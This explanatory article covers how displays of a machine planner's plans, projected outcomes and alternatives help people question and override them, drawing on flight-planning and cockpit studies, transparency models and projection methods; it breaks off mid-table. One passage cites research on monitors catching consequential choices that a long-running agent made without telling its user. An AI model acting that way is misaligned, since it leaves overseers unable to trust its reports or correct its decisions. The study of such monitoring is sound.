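# Showing a machine planner's projected outcomes and alternatives to the people who must question and override its plans

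## What a machine planner does and what its human teammates need to see

A machine planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Some planners search through possible sequences, and others apply a policy learned from data. Language-model agents plan too. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts planning first among the characteristics of such agents and gives the example of an agent that outlines an essay, researches it online and then writes the draft. Older applications of machine planning include rerouting military convoys and assigning groups of uncrewed vehicles to tasks.

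In most of these settings, a person remains responsible for the result and can accept, change or stop the plan. They usually see the plan on a display, which may show the actions, the reasons for them, the projected outcome (what the planner predicts will happen if someone carries out the plan) and one or more alternatives (other plans for the same situation). The person has this role because the planner can be wrong, so a good display has to help them notice when it is.

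### A drone in a headwind

Suppose a drone carrying medicine to a clinic meets a headwind while a dispatcher watches the flight. The planner has three plans to offer.

| Plan | What happens | Chance that the medicine arrives | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The drone flies on | 85% | 30 minutes | 79 |
| B | The drone stops to charge, then continues | 97% | 55 minutes | 86 |
| C | The drone returns and the medicine goes by road | 99% | 120 minutes | 75 |

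The planner scores each plan by taking its chance of success in percentage points and subtracting 0.2 for every minute of delay. Plan A gets 85 − 6 = 79, Plan B gets 97 − 11 = 86 and Plan C gets 99 − 24 = 75, so the planner recommends B. Under this rule, one percentage point of success is worth five minutes of delay. A dispatcher who sees only the words "Plan B recommended" cannot know about that trade-off and might well disagree with it.

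### The parts of a planning problem

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a classical planning problem as five things: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a cost for each action. A state is the list of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact not on the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To work out the state after an action, the planner removes the facts that the action makes false from the current list and adds the ones it makes true.

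For the drone, the preconditions of "charge at the pad" might be that the pad is within range and unoccupied. The action's effect is to make "battery full" true. The goal usually describes only part of a state. For example, "medicine at the clinic" must be true at the end, but the drone's final location may not matter.

A plan is valid if carrying out its actions in order from the initial state reaches the goal. It is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. In this classical form, the result of every action is certain. The drone's planner has to allow for chance, so it gives each plan a probability of reaching the goal and ranks plans by a score instead of by total cost. A planner can estimate this probability by running many rollouts, which are simulations of the plan from the current state to its end, and calculating the fraction that succeed.

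### Best by the planner's model and wrong in the world

The facts, actions, goal and costs together make up the planner's model. An "optimal" plan is the best one only according to that model. If the model is faulty, the planner can compare plans correctly and still choose a bad one.

The charging pad might be out of order, for instance, with no record of it in the planner's data. Plan B's real chance of success is then lower than 97%. If it is below 90%, Plan A has the higher true score, but the planner still recommends B. Or the patient might need the medicine within 40 minutes. Only Plan A would deliver it in time, but the scoring rule subtracts the same 0.2 for every minute and doesn't account for deadlines, so B still scores 86. The weight may also be wrong for the case. At 0.5 per minute, Plan A would score 70 and Plan B 69.5.

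Some planners can represent uncertainty in their models. Sreedharan and colleagues describe models that mark some preconditions and effects as possible rather than definite. For example, the pad might need someone on site to unlock it. Each uncertain precondition or effect doubles the number of models the planner has to consider, so *k* of them give 2<sup>*k*</sup> models, and ten give 1,024. This covers only the uncertainties that somebody thought to write down, so a planner whose vocabulary contains no fact about a locked pad cannot represent that problem.

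The person also has a model, and it can be wrong too. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) covers the case where a robot plans with one model and a human judges the plan with another. A plan that is optimal in the robot's model may then look wasteful or even impossible to the human. A dispatcher who does not know that the drone can recharge on the way will think the landing in Plan B is pointless. Disagreement between the person and the planner is therefore a sign that at least one of their models needs correcting, though it does not show which.

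The comparison is harder with a language-model agent, which generally has no written list of preconditions and effects for a designer to display. Sreedharan and colleagues note that many systems built from data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary.

### Understanding, questioning and overriding

Understanding a plan means knowing what actions it contains, why the planner chose them, and what outcomes it projects. Questioning a plan means testing it. The dispatcher might ask why the planner chose B rather than A (a contrastive question), or what it would recommend if the wind dropped. An override is a human decision that replaces, changes or stops the plan. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A dispatcher may understand Plan B perfectly but be unable to refuse it, or may have a stop button but no basis for deciding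 when to press it.

Military writers worry particularly about people who can act on a computer's output without understanding it. One premise in the debate over autonomous weapons is that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not exercising acceptable human control. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that this principle should also cover AI systems that recommend courses of action to commanders.

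*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) draws on earlier work to list four properties of transparent automation. Observability gives the person and the machine a shared frame of reference. Broadening lets the person compare several solutions in a "what if" mode, and directability lets them modify the machine's assumptions and guide its problem solving. Adaptability means that the plan should commit resources step by step and leave room to change course. For example, a drone can still turn back from a charging stop, but it may lack the battery to do so once it has flown on into the wind.

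European law makes similar demands. Under the AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Only part of the Act applies so far. Legislators amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

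How much of this a person can do depends on the time available. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a retrospective account of the reasons for an action or recommendation. In the committee's opinion, people under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly help them understand the system better for next time. When people have time to read and think, both can affect the current decision. A dispatcher whose drone is losing charge in the wind has little time. Developers who use coding agents often have more, and *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites a finding that they monitored little in real time and relied more on reviewing the work afterwards.

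### Situation awareness

The usual account of what an operator needs to know comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defines three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. At the first level, a dispatcher sees the wind speed, the battery reading and the drone's position. At the second, they understand that the wind is using up the charge the drone needs for the rest of the trip. At the third, they foresee that the drone may come down before it reaches the clinic.

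Transparency is how much a display shows of a planner's intentions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty, while situation awareness is what a person knows about the situation. A busy operator can have poor situation awareness even when the display contains everything relevant, because they did not read it or could not make sense of it. Showing that a display is transparent is therefore only part of showing that it works.

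### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues built on Endsley's levels to propose the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information a display can give about an intelligent agent. They also drew on an earlier proposal that operators should be able to see an automated system's purpose, process and performance.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the drone, these are its position and battery, its destination, and its plan to land at the pad and charge. Level 2 covers the reasoning and constraints behind the proposal. These include the headwind, the energy lost to it, the weight of 0.2 per minute and the resulting scores. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the chance of success or failure. For the drone, it shows a 97% chance of arrival after 55 minutes and how much a change in the wind could alter those figures.

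The levels follow Endsley's order but do not build on one another as hers do. Chen and colleagues treat them as different aspects of transparency, and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. In the drone example, a dispatcher who has heard that the charging pad is broken can reject Plan B from level 1 alone, because the proposed action names the pad. A dispatcher who knows of the 40-minute deadline can reject it from the projected time of 55 minutes at level 3. But the shortened display would hide a badly chosen weight on time, which appears only at level 2.

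The boundaries between levels are loose in places. Chen and colleagues put trade-offs between alternatives at level 2, although the quantities being traded are often projected outcomes, and they list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Designers can use the model as a checklist of what to include, but it is less useful for deciding how much. More information gives the operator more to read, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise unless the display does some of the work, for example by calculating the chance of success. Later experiments have compared displays that include different combinations of the levels.

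The place of uncertainty has shifted. The original model puts it at level 3, as uncertainty about projections. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) keeps it there, but some experiments it reviews add uncertainty as a separate layer on top of the other three. The National Academies committee, following a model by Endsley and a co-author, finds uncertainty at every stage. The wind reading may be old or the sensor poor, the software may have misread a failing battery as the effect of wind, and the wind may change in the next half hour. The decision itself is also uncertain, and the 97% is an estimate of whether the chosen plan will bring the desired result. All such figures depend on the model that produced them, so if the planner has no record of the broken pad, its 97% doesn't account for it. The committee singles out systems that cannot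 recognise when they are near their limits as a subject for research.

Researchers have applied these ideas to newer kinds of agent. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses transparency levels to decide what an agent should communicate, and argues that people need very little information to infer an agent's intent in a familiar task, but more during planning and when uncertainty is high. *From Review to Reuse* uses "process transparency" to mean how an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states, and reports earlier findings that extra execution detail can make an agent's behaviour harder to follow. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) cites the same human-factors research on situation awareness and reliance, and tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that a long-running agent made without pointing them out to the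 user. In SAT terms, the user of such an agent may see a goal and a finished result but not the decisions between them.

### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves. Teammates have a shared mental model when they understand the task, the plan and their roles similarly enough to predict one another's actions. The 2018 review of SAT research describes how human teams coordinate better when they develop compatible knowledge of their environment, their equipment, each other's skills and their usual patterns of interaction. It proposes that people and machine agents need something similar, in which the machine shows its goals, reasoning and projections, and the person can correct them or supply missing information. In one example, an agent plans around three constraints, but the operator knows from intelligence reports that one of them is unimportant.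 Unless the agent displays its reasoning, the operator may never realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

Armies use briefings to check that people understand a plan. Madison and colleagues describe a confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words and explain how they mean to carry out their part. A back briefing covers routes, timings, risks and resources in detail. Madison and colleagues cite the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003 as an example of what can happen without these briefings. Units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and amid the confusion an American aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. A machine planner's display resembles a back briefing because it sets out what the planner will do and with what resources, but it does not by itself establish whether the dispatcher has understood.

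Mental models are mismatched when, for example, the dispatcher expects the drone to keep flying but the planner has scheduled a landing. A shared model can also be wrong. If the dispatcher and the planner both rely on the same out-of-date record of the charging pad, they will predict each other's choices correctly and still agree on a bad plan.

### Proper use, overreliance and correct rejection

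A recommendation and a person's response to it can each be right or wrong. Chen and colleagues combine the two in a table of possible results, which the drone example can illustrate. In the first two rows, Plan B is the best choice. In the others, Plan A is best because the patient needs the medicine within 40 minutes and only Plan A can deliver it in time.

| Recommendation of Plan B | Dispatcher's response | Result |
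|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts B | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it and chooses A | Disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts B | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses A | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses C | Error: a bad plan replaced by another bad plan |

Overreliance is also called "misuse", and Chen and colleagues use "proper disuse" for correct rejection in the sense given here. The last row matters for design because a successful override requires the dispatcher to spot the bad plan and replace it with a better one. If the display offers no alternatives, the dispatcher has to invent one.

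Anyone judging a decision has to ask which plan was best when the choice was made, because the outcome of a single flight does not show which row the decision belongs in. Plan B fails three times in a hundred even when every figure behind it is correct, and a dispatcher who wrongly insists on Plan A will still see the medicine arrive 85 times in a hundred.

Overreliance can lead to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, or errors of commission, where they follow the machine despite signs that it is wrong. Operators can also rely on a machine too little, which is called disuse and often results from too many false alarms. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly argues that people supervising AI agents fail at oversight when they trust a fallible agent too much or a reliable one too little.

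Chen and colleagues state that greater transparency need not increase trust. If a planner is unreliable and the display makes this plain, people should trust it less. They want a transparent interface to produce high rates of both proper use and correct rejection, which need to be measured separately. If 90% of a planner's plans are right, a dispatcher who accepts every plan without looking will make the right choice 90% of the time but won't catch any of the bad plans.

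## Deciding whether the person or the planner proposes first

Before designing the rest of the display, a designer has to decide whether the person or the planner proposes a plan first. A dispatcher who sees "Plan B recommended" before looking at the map starts by judging Plan B, while one who has to draft a route starts by considering the wind and the battery. The table lists five arrangements, using the drone example.

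| Arrangement | What the dispatcher does | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Draws a route | Works out the route's time, battery use and chance of success |
| Setting constraints | States limits, such as arrival within 40 minutes | Searches for the best plan within those limits |
| Unasked recommendation | Accepts, changes or refuses the plan | Recommends a plan as soon as it detects the headwind |
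| Criticism | Drafts a plan | Points out faults, such as a charging pad out of range |
| Evidence only | Picks options to examine and chooses one | Gives evidence for and against each option without recommending any |

Many systems combine several of these approaches. For example, a planner that searches within the dispatcher's limits can also let the dispatcher draw a route by hand.

### The flight-planning experiment

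Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, built a program for changing an airliner's route in flight. They compared having pilots draft routes themselves, having pilots set constraints for the program to meet, and having the program recommend a route without being asked. The program showed current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map of the United States, where a pilot could compare up to four routes.

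Thirty airline pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten to each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot clicked on the navigation points the aircraft should pass through, and the computer filled in altitudes, arrival time and fuel.
- The constraints version added a search tool. The pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation they would allow, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
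- The automatic version had both tools and also showed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. For this suggestion, it allowed no turbulence and no precipitation.

All three versions gave access to the same weather data. The pilots thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order. The figures below are numbers of pilots out of ten.

| Case | What the pilots did | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
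|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | Tried routes both north and south of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Chose a less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | Tried routes both north and south | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Tried more than one general direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
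| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Chose the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | Tried more than one general direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route change. The comparison comes from Case 3, where four pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with one who had only the sketching tool. The route ran between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could have grown and joined. The computer suggested it because it treated the forecast as certain. If the limits had allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it would have suggested a better route to the west.

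The fourfold difference is based on five pilots. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.30, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the design affected pilots' choices is stronger in Case 1 (*p* < 0.004) and Case 2 (*p* < 0.044), although none of the routes they chose in those cases was unacceptable.

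### How the early suggestion changed pilots' thinking

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all thirty pilots went north of it. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early, which brought it close to the storm's forecast position. Eighteen of the twenty pilots who had the search tool chose this route. They typically looked at it on the national map, checked the time and fuel, and decided it was fine.

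Most of the sketchers stayed farther north. To draw a route, they had to choose each navigation point, so they zoomed in where the shorter and longer routes divided. There they could see how near the shorter one came to the storm, and they began to talk about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One sketcher moved his southern alternative because the storm "could move a little further south". Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to reduce this kind of thinking in general, but they did not foresee it in Case 1.

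The suggestion did not always make pilots explore less. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version tried more than one general direction, so at least three of the four who accepted the eastern route had also worked out an alternative. Several pilots in this group produced a western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the computer's suggested route without considering that the storms on either side might grow. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

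Smith and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because these pilots did check the suggestion but gave too little thought to the uncertainty in the forecast. They propose designing for the particular views and comparisons that people need in a given situation, since keeping a person involved does not guarantee that they will look at the right things.

Drafting also had drawbacks. In Case 2, four sketchers went south, which took eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north would have. Three sketchers had not opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds to the south. In Case 3, one sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have. He had picked his way from one navigation point to the next and never compared the whole route with a western one.

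People may disagree with a planner for good reasons, as in Case 4. The northern route was slightly faster, but the storm was moving towards it. A third of the pilots accepted three more minutes and about 2% more fuel to pass safely to the south. If a planner offers only the most efficient route, these pilots have to find their own, so they still need a drafting tool.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) considers the pilot and dispatcher results together and concludes that a recommendation given early in a person's evaluation affects how they assess the situation and compare alternatives, and that a poor recommendation can strongly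 push them towards a poor decision. This matters because designers usually rely on the person to catch the cases that the planner handles badly.

### Recommendations and hints in the cockpit

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a similar question with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport when they could not continue to their destination. All had a table of nearby airports showing weather, runway conditions, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots had only this table. Eight had a version that recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another eight had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but recommended nothing. The last eight had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

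In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual substitute, but other flights to Hamburg would be heading there too, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything missing from the table.

| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
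|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | 5 |
| Highlights | 4 | 3 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 | 5 |

Only the version with recommendations and no earlier highlights made the error significantly more common than the table alone did (one-sided *p* = 0.02). The table-only version does slightly less well in the right-hand column, because two of its pilots avoided Hanover for reasons unrelated to traffic. By that measure, pilots who saw highlights and then recommendations did just as well as the table-only pilots. The groups are too small to rank the versions with confidence.

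The system also influenced pilots when it withheld a recommendation. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good choice. Pilots knew the runways were safe but found the red hard to ignore, and some viewed Hanover more favourably as a result.

One pilot compared the problem to a captain and a first officer choosing an airport. If the captain names one first, the first officer will probably agree, so the captain should let the first officer speak first. Several pilots suggested that the system should likewise wait for them to decide before showing its recommendation. Designers use this step, among others, to make reviewers think for themselves.

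### Adding information with and without a recommendation

Many transparency studies have given people extra information and a recommendation together, making it hard to tell which had an effect. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) varied the two independently. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, using a display whose information and recommendations were sometimes wrong. Different groups saw no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each participant worked both with and without recommendations.

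Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. An average accuracy score would not show this loss.

Additional information also made decisions faster, reduced the workload people reported and increased their trust, but it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. Without a recommendation, people examined the information more closely, but this did not lead to significantly better choices. Removing the recommendation and adding more detail may therefore increase users' trust in the system without improving their decisions.

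### A planner that criticises the person's draft

A critiquing system takes a description of the problem and a person's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends such systems for open-ended work where nobody can give the machine complete knowledge, or where users are unwilling to hand over the decision. A critiquing system can be useful even if it lacks the information to produce a good plan itself. For example, it could warn the dispatcher that the charging pad is out of range even if it has no data on the patient's deadline.

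RADAR applies this idea to planning. People make the plan, and RADAR checks their work so far against its model of the task. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) calls RADAR "proactive" because it raises problems while people are still planning.

RADAR finds landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point, by working backwards from the goal to the present state. If every route to the goal passes through condition A, A is a landmark. If every route passes through either A or B, "A or B" is a disjunctive landmark. When no available action can reach a landmark, the goal is impossible and RADAR raises an alert. If the obstacle is a shortage of something, RADAR suggests obtaining more. It repeats the analysis whenever the situation or the draft changes.

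Vadlamudi and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting example. For a small fire, RADAR shows the commander that the plan will need either big or small fire engines. The commander tries to send big engines, but RADAR blocks the action because there are not enough. The commander requests more and completes the plan. For a big fire, RADAR displays a warning that the plan needs big engines and more rescuers. It also lists actions that could complete the draft, so it does somewhat more than critique the plan.

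RADAR will not warn the commander about a closed road that is missing from its model, and the commander's knowledge may also have gaps. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a commander does not know that they must inform the fire chief before sending big engines. When the commander questions this step, RADAR reports the difference between its model and the commander's. An extension, *RADAR-X* (2020), lets the user propose a different plan and receive an explanation or a revised suggestion.

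The evidence for RADAR's usefulness is thin. Vadlamudi and colleagues surveyed seven people, who all thought the alerts were relevant and felt the alerts improved their awareness of the situation. Six felt in control of the process. Four wanted an alert to stop them from sending out a faulty plan, while the others preferred a warning they could ignore. The survey did not measure whether anyone made a better plan or caught a mistake in the model.

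### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for withholding recommendations. Its proposal, "evaluative AI", lets the person choose which possibilities to examine and gives evidence for and against each one. The system may still rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The paper argues that good decision-making involves comparing possibilities, and a recommendation focuses attention on only one. Explaining the recommendation doesn't solve this, because the explanation is also about the machine's choice.

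*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) builds a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that evidence *e* gives to hypothesis *h* is

log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)].

The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a charging pad fails to answer a signal 30% of the time when it is broken and 5% of the time when it works. The ratio is 6 and the weight is about 1.8, so a failure to answer is evidence that the pad is broken. A dispatcher could see this weight without a recommendation about where to send the drone.

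The idea did poorly in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). Evidence for and against the options did not improve people's decisions, and everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Many participants read it only superficially. The study lists several reasons not to reject the idea altogether, including the need for better systems and for tests in specialist fields with higher stakes. Still, the result is a problem for the argument, because a person who barely reads the evidence gains little from choosing which evidence to see.

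### Time pressure, novices and reliable planners

Time pressure strengthens the case for having the planner propose first, although recommendations do not always save time. In an engine-failure scenario, Zhang and colleagues found that, compared with pilots who had only the table, those with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster, those with highlights 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. In a more urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack, pilots with only the table were about as fast as those with recommendations because they simply checked the nearest airport. Pilots with both recommendations and highlights were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (*p* = 0.073). Many had already chosen an airport in case of emergency, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their choice.

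There is a case for using quiet periods to help people prepare and having the planner recommend a plan when something goes wrong, because drafting from scratch is risky in an emergency. In the flight-planning experiment, two participants who sketched their own routes made six attempts in Case 3 before settling on one, and a drone with a falling battery may not leave time for that. Giving the planner constraints is quicker if the person can state the right limits. A planner that critiques the person's plan helps only once there is a draft, but the draft can be one that the dispatcher prepared earlier.

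There is less evidence about novices. The flight-planning studies used professionals, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR as a tool for experts who know the domain but cannot work out every plan unaided. Novices are likely to find drafting harder, since even some experienced pilots could not interpret the wind charts. Recommendations would give novices a workable starting point, but their limited knowledge would make bad recommendations harder to spot.

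Information about past attempts may help novices plan for themselves. In *Better Plans, Better Outcomes* (2026), 252 computing students received previews of their programming assignments and statistics from earlier classes. The students made more cautious and realistic plans and followed them more closely. Those who kept to their plans also got better marks, though more diligent students might have done both anyway. A similar display could show a new dispatcher how long comparable flights took and how often they failed, although the study did not test a machine planner.

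With a highly reliable planner, an early recommendation will usually help. Whether it helps on balance also depends on how costly the rare mistakes are. A rough calculation from the flight-planning experiment shows why. In Case 2, four of ten sketchers used 3% more fuel than necessary, while nobody with the automatic version did, so the suggestion saved an average of 1.2%. In Case 3, it raised acceptance of a bad plan from 10% to 40%. If a fraction *p* of suggestions are bad, and accepting one costs *L* flights' worth of fuel, the suggestion is worthwhile when

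(1 − *p*) × 0.012 > *p* × 0.3 × *L*.

The two sides balance when *L* is about 4 if one suggestion in a hundred is bad, and about 40 if one in a thousand is. The harm from flying into a severe thunderstorm could far exceed either value. These figures are illustrative because the counts are small, but they show that a planner can be right 99.9% of the time and still be a poor choice to propose first when its errors are dangerous and people seldom catch them.

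## Projecting outcomes and displaying them

Whoever proposes the plan, the person judging it needs to know whether the medicine will arrive, how soon, and what might go wrong on the way. A dispatcher could work this out unaided, but a planner with a simulator can do it faster and for many more combinations of wind and battery level.

### From a plan to a projection

The drone's planner can project the outcome of Plan A, flying on to the clinic, in five steps.

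1. It copies the current state: the drone's position, battery charge and load, the latest wind reading, and the time of each reading. Working on a copy keeps the simulation from affecting the real flight.
2. It simulates the plan from that copy, ten seconds at a time. At each step it draws a wind speed from the range in the forecast, works out the distance covered and the charge used, and applies the plan's next action. The rollout ends when the drone arrives or the battery runs out. The planner does this 1,000 times with different winds.
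3. For each rollout, it records whether the drone arrived, when, with how much charge, and where it came down if it failed.
4. It summarises the records. The drone arrives in 850 of the 1,000 rollouts, so the projected chance of arrival is 850 ÷ 1,000, or 85%.
5. It draws the result on a timeline, a map or a resource curve.

The fourth step can mislead even when the simulation is good. Plan A's time of 30 minutes describes only the 850 flights that arrive, because the other 150 have no arrival time. If a stronger wind brings down the slowest flights, they drop out of the calculation and the typical time looks better. The display should therefore show the time next to the chance of arrival. Averages over all the rollouts can also hide failures. If the successful flights land with an average charge of 14%, the average over all 1,000 is about 12%, which looks like a safe margin although 150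 drones have run flat.

The planner also has to record what the person cares about. For a 40-minute deadline, the useful figure is the number of rollouts that arrive in time, which might be 820 out of 1,000 for Plan A and close to zero for Plan B.

### Timelines, maps and resource curves

Each kind of picture suits a different question.

| Display | What it can show for Plan A | What it leaves out |
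|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The likely range of arrival times, and the last moment when the drone can still turn back | Where a failed flight comes down |
| Map | The route, and the places where the 150 failed flights end | How much charge remains along the way |
| Resource curve | Battery charge minute by minute, with a band for the spread between rollouts | What lies under the drone when the charge runs out |

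Averaging routes can also mislead the dispatcher. If half the rollouts pass north of a hill and half pass south, the average route runs into the hill, although no simulated drone went there. Drawing a few individual rollouts avoids this. For Plan A, drawing a typical arrival, a late arrival and a flight that comes down before reaching its destination would show the dispatcher more than a single averaged route would.

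### How far ahead, how many futures and how much detail

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that language-model agents should show simulated futures before anyone commits to an action. At present, He and Lim argue, a user typically approves one step at a time and has to imagine the consequences. In their example, an agent booking a trip across several cities proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, which the user might well approve. With simulation, the user also sees that the short connection carries a 30% risk from delays, that a later flight removes the risk for $50 more, and that a flight into a different airport is possible. The paper reports no user study, so it is not evidence that people would choose better with simulation. It sets out three choices that any designer of projections has to make.

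Lookahead depth is how far into the future the simulation runs. A rollout of Plan A that stops after 20 minutes would miss a battery that runs out after 28. But errors build up over a long simulation. If a simulator gets each step of an agent's task right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36%. The right depth also depends on how far ahead the planner plans, because a display cannot show more of a plan than the planner has made. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) notes that some rule-based air traffic agents plan only the next instruction, while a search-based agent might plan an aircraft's whole flight through a sector.

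Designers must choose the number of futures, which He and Lim call exploration breadth, for the display as well as for the computation. A thousand rollouts give a steadier estimate than ten, but they are too many for a user to read. He and Lim want the displayed futures to differ in ways that matter to the decision, since a single future can give the user tunnel vision and many similar ones add reading without helping the user decide.

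The level of detail, or granularity, of a projection affects its speed and accuracy. Simulating a 30-minute flight in ten-second steps takes 180 steps, so 1,000 rollouts take 180,000. Five-minute steps would reduce that to 6,000, but a gust that drains the battery for one minute would not show up separately, because each step averages five minutes. For software agents, running the code gives a detailed projection, and having a language model sketch the result gives a rough one. He and Lim suggest choosing the level of detail according to how critical the task is.

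### Learned policies and their intended outcomes

Some planners have no simulator to run. A policy learned by trial and error may store only a value, Q(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each state *s*. The value estimates the total reward that will follow if the planner takes that action and then follows its policy. It does not show which outcomes would produce that reward, so a value of 80 could mean a guaranteed reward of 80 or an 80% chance of 100.

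An intended-outcome explanation shows the future behind the value. While the policy is learning, the program keeps a second table, H(*s*, *a*), which estimates how often the planner will later visit every state and take every action. After each step, it updates both tables in the same way:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

H(*s*, *a*) ← H(*s*, *a*) + α [1(*s*, *a*) + γ H(*s*′, *a*′) − H(*s*, *a*)]

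Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later events count for less. The term 1(*s*, *a*) adds one visit to the current state and action. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying each expected visit in H by its reward and summing the results gives exactly Q, so the explanation accounts for the whole value.

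Suppose a learned policy gives the action "land at the charging pad" a value of 97, where a delivery earns 100 and later rewards count in full. The second table might show 1 expected visit to "charging at the pad" and 0.97 expected visits to "medicine at the clinic". A dispatcher who knows that the pad is broken can see that the value of 97 depends on charging there.

The designer has to plan for this before training starts, because the finished Q values do not contain the information. The second table is also large, needing a million entries for 1,000 combinations of state and action. It reflects the training experience, so if the pad always worked during training, the table will show the drone charging there whatever the pad's condition is today.

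### Language models as simulators

A designer can also ask a language model what would happen next. This works in any field that the model can describe, including fields that have no simulator. He and Lim warn that the answers may contain invented details, omit important dependencies or be too optimistic.

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2026 studies that found pretrained models are not yet faithful or consistent stand-ins for real environments. Its experiment used agents that operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard. At each step the agent proposed three actions, and a judge, the same model with a different prompt, chose one. Some judges saw no prediction, some read a language model's description of the next one to three screens, and some saw the real future screens, which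 the researchers obtained by saving the state of a virtual computer, trying the action and then restoring the saved state.

The table gives the percentage of 360 tasks completed within 50 steps when the agent also had a tutorial for the task. The ranges cover predictions of one, two and three steps.

| Model | No prediction | Predictions by a language model | Real future screens |
|---|---|---|---|
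| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 39.3–40.2 | 43.1–47.5 |
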